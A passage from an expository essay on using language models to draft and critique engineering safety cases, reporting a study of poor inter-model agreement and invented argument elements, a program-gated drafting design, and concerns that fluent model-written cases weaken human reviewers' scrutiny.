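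The models were much less reliable as judges. Each model also rated the cases from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect). The average ratings were fairly similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but the individual ratings hardly agreed. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Of the 12 values, 9 were below zero and the highest was about 0.15. A developer could therefore get a different verdict by asking a different model. Wassyng and his colleagues described the same problem with inspectors.

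All four models also referred to parts of an argument that did not exist. They sometimes failed to list all the duplicated labels in a diagram even when told to look for them, a clerical task that an ordinary program could do perfectly.

A larger limitation of the study is that there was no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so the researchers could not count how many the models found or missed. Instead, one of the paper's authors rated all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were. A review can be all of these things and still miss the most dangerous flaw. The cases were also small, with between 24 and 76 elements each, while an air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. AI companies have since released much more capable models, so the error rates are probably out of date, but better models would not make up for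 the lack of a known set of flaws to test them against.

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a design in which a language model drafts the claims in an assurance argument and an ordinary program decides whether to admit them to the official record. The program rejects any claim that has no link to an approved source, unless the draft marks it as an assumption for a person to approve. It also checks that the required steps are present, that no two claims directly contradict each other, and that the record shows which model wrote each part and who edited it.

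Such a program could reliably stop a model from making claims without citing evidence, but it could not check whether the evidence supports them. Moghaddam acknowledges that linking a claim to a source does not make it correct. The SMIRK claim that the safety cage worked would have easily passed this check, because it had plenty of evidence and the flaw was in the warrant. Moghaddam supports the design with worked examples but has not measured how it performs in use.

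Having a model write the argument creates a further problem, even if the argument has no mistakes in it. Haddon-Cave thinks of a safety case as an aid to thinking, and the clinical teams found hazards because they had to work through their own procedures. A team that receives a finished case from a model has not done this work. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants who had never seen an aircraft produced large amounts of paperwork about it. A language model can do the same far more cheaply, and its fluent prose gives a busy reviewer little reason to ask questions.

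Models are probably safer to use as critics than as authors. If a model invents a defeater, an engineer loses some time finding out that it is false, but an invented reason to believe that a system is safe could lead someone to approve the system. However, a model can easily produce hundreds of objections, and engineers who have dismissed many of them may check the rest less carefully.
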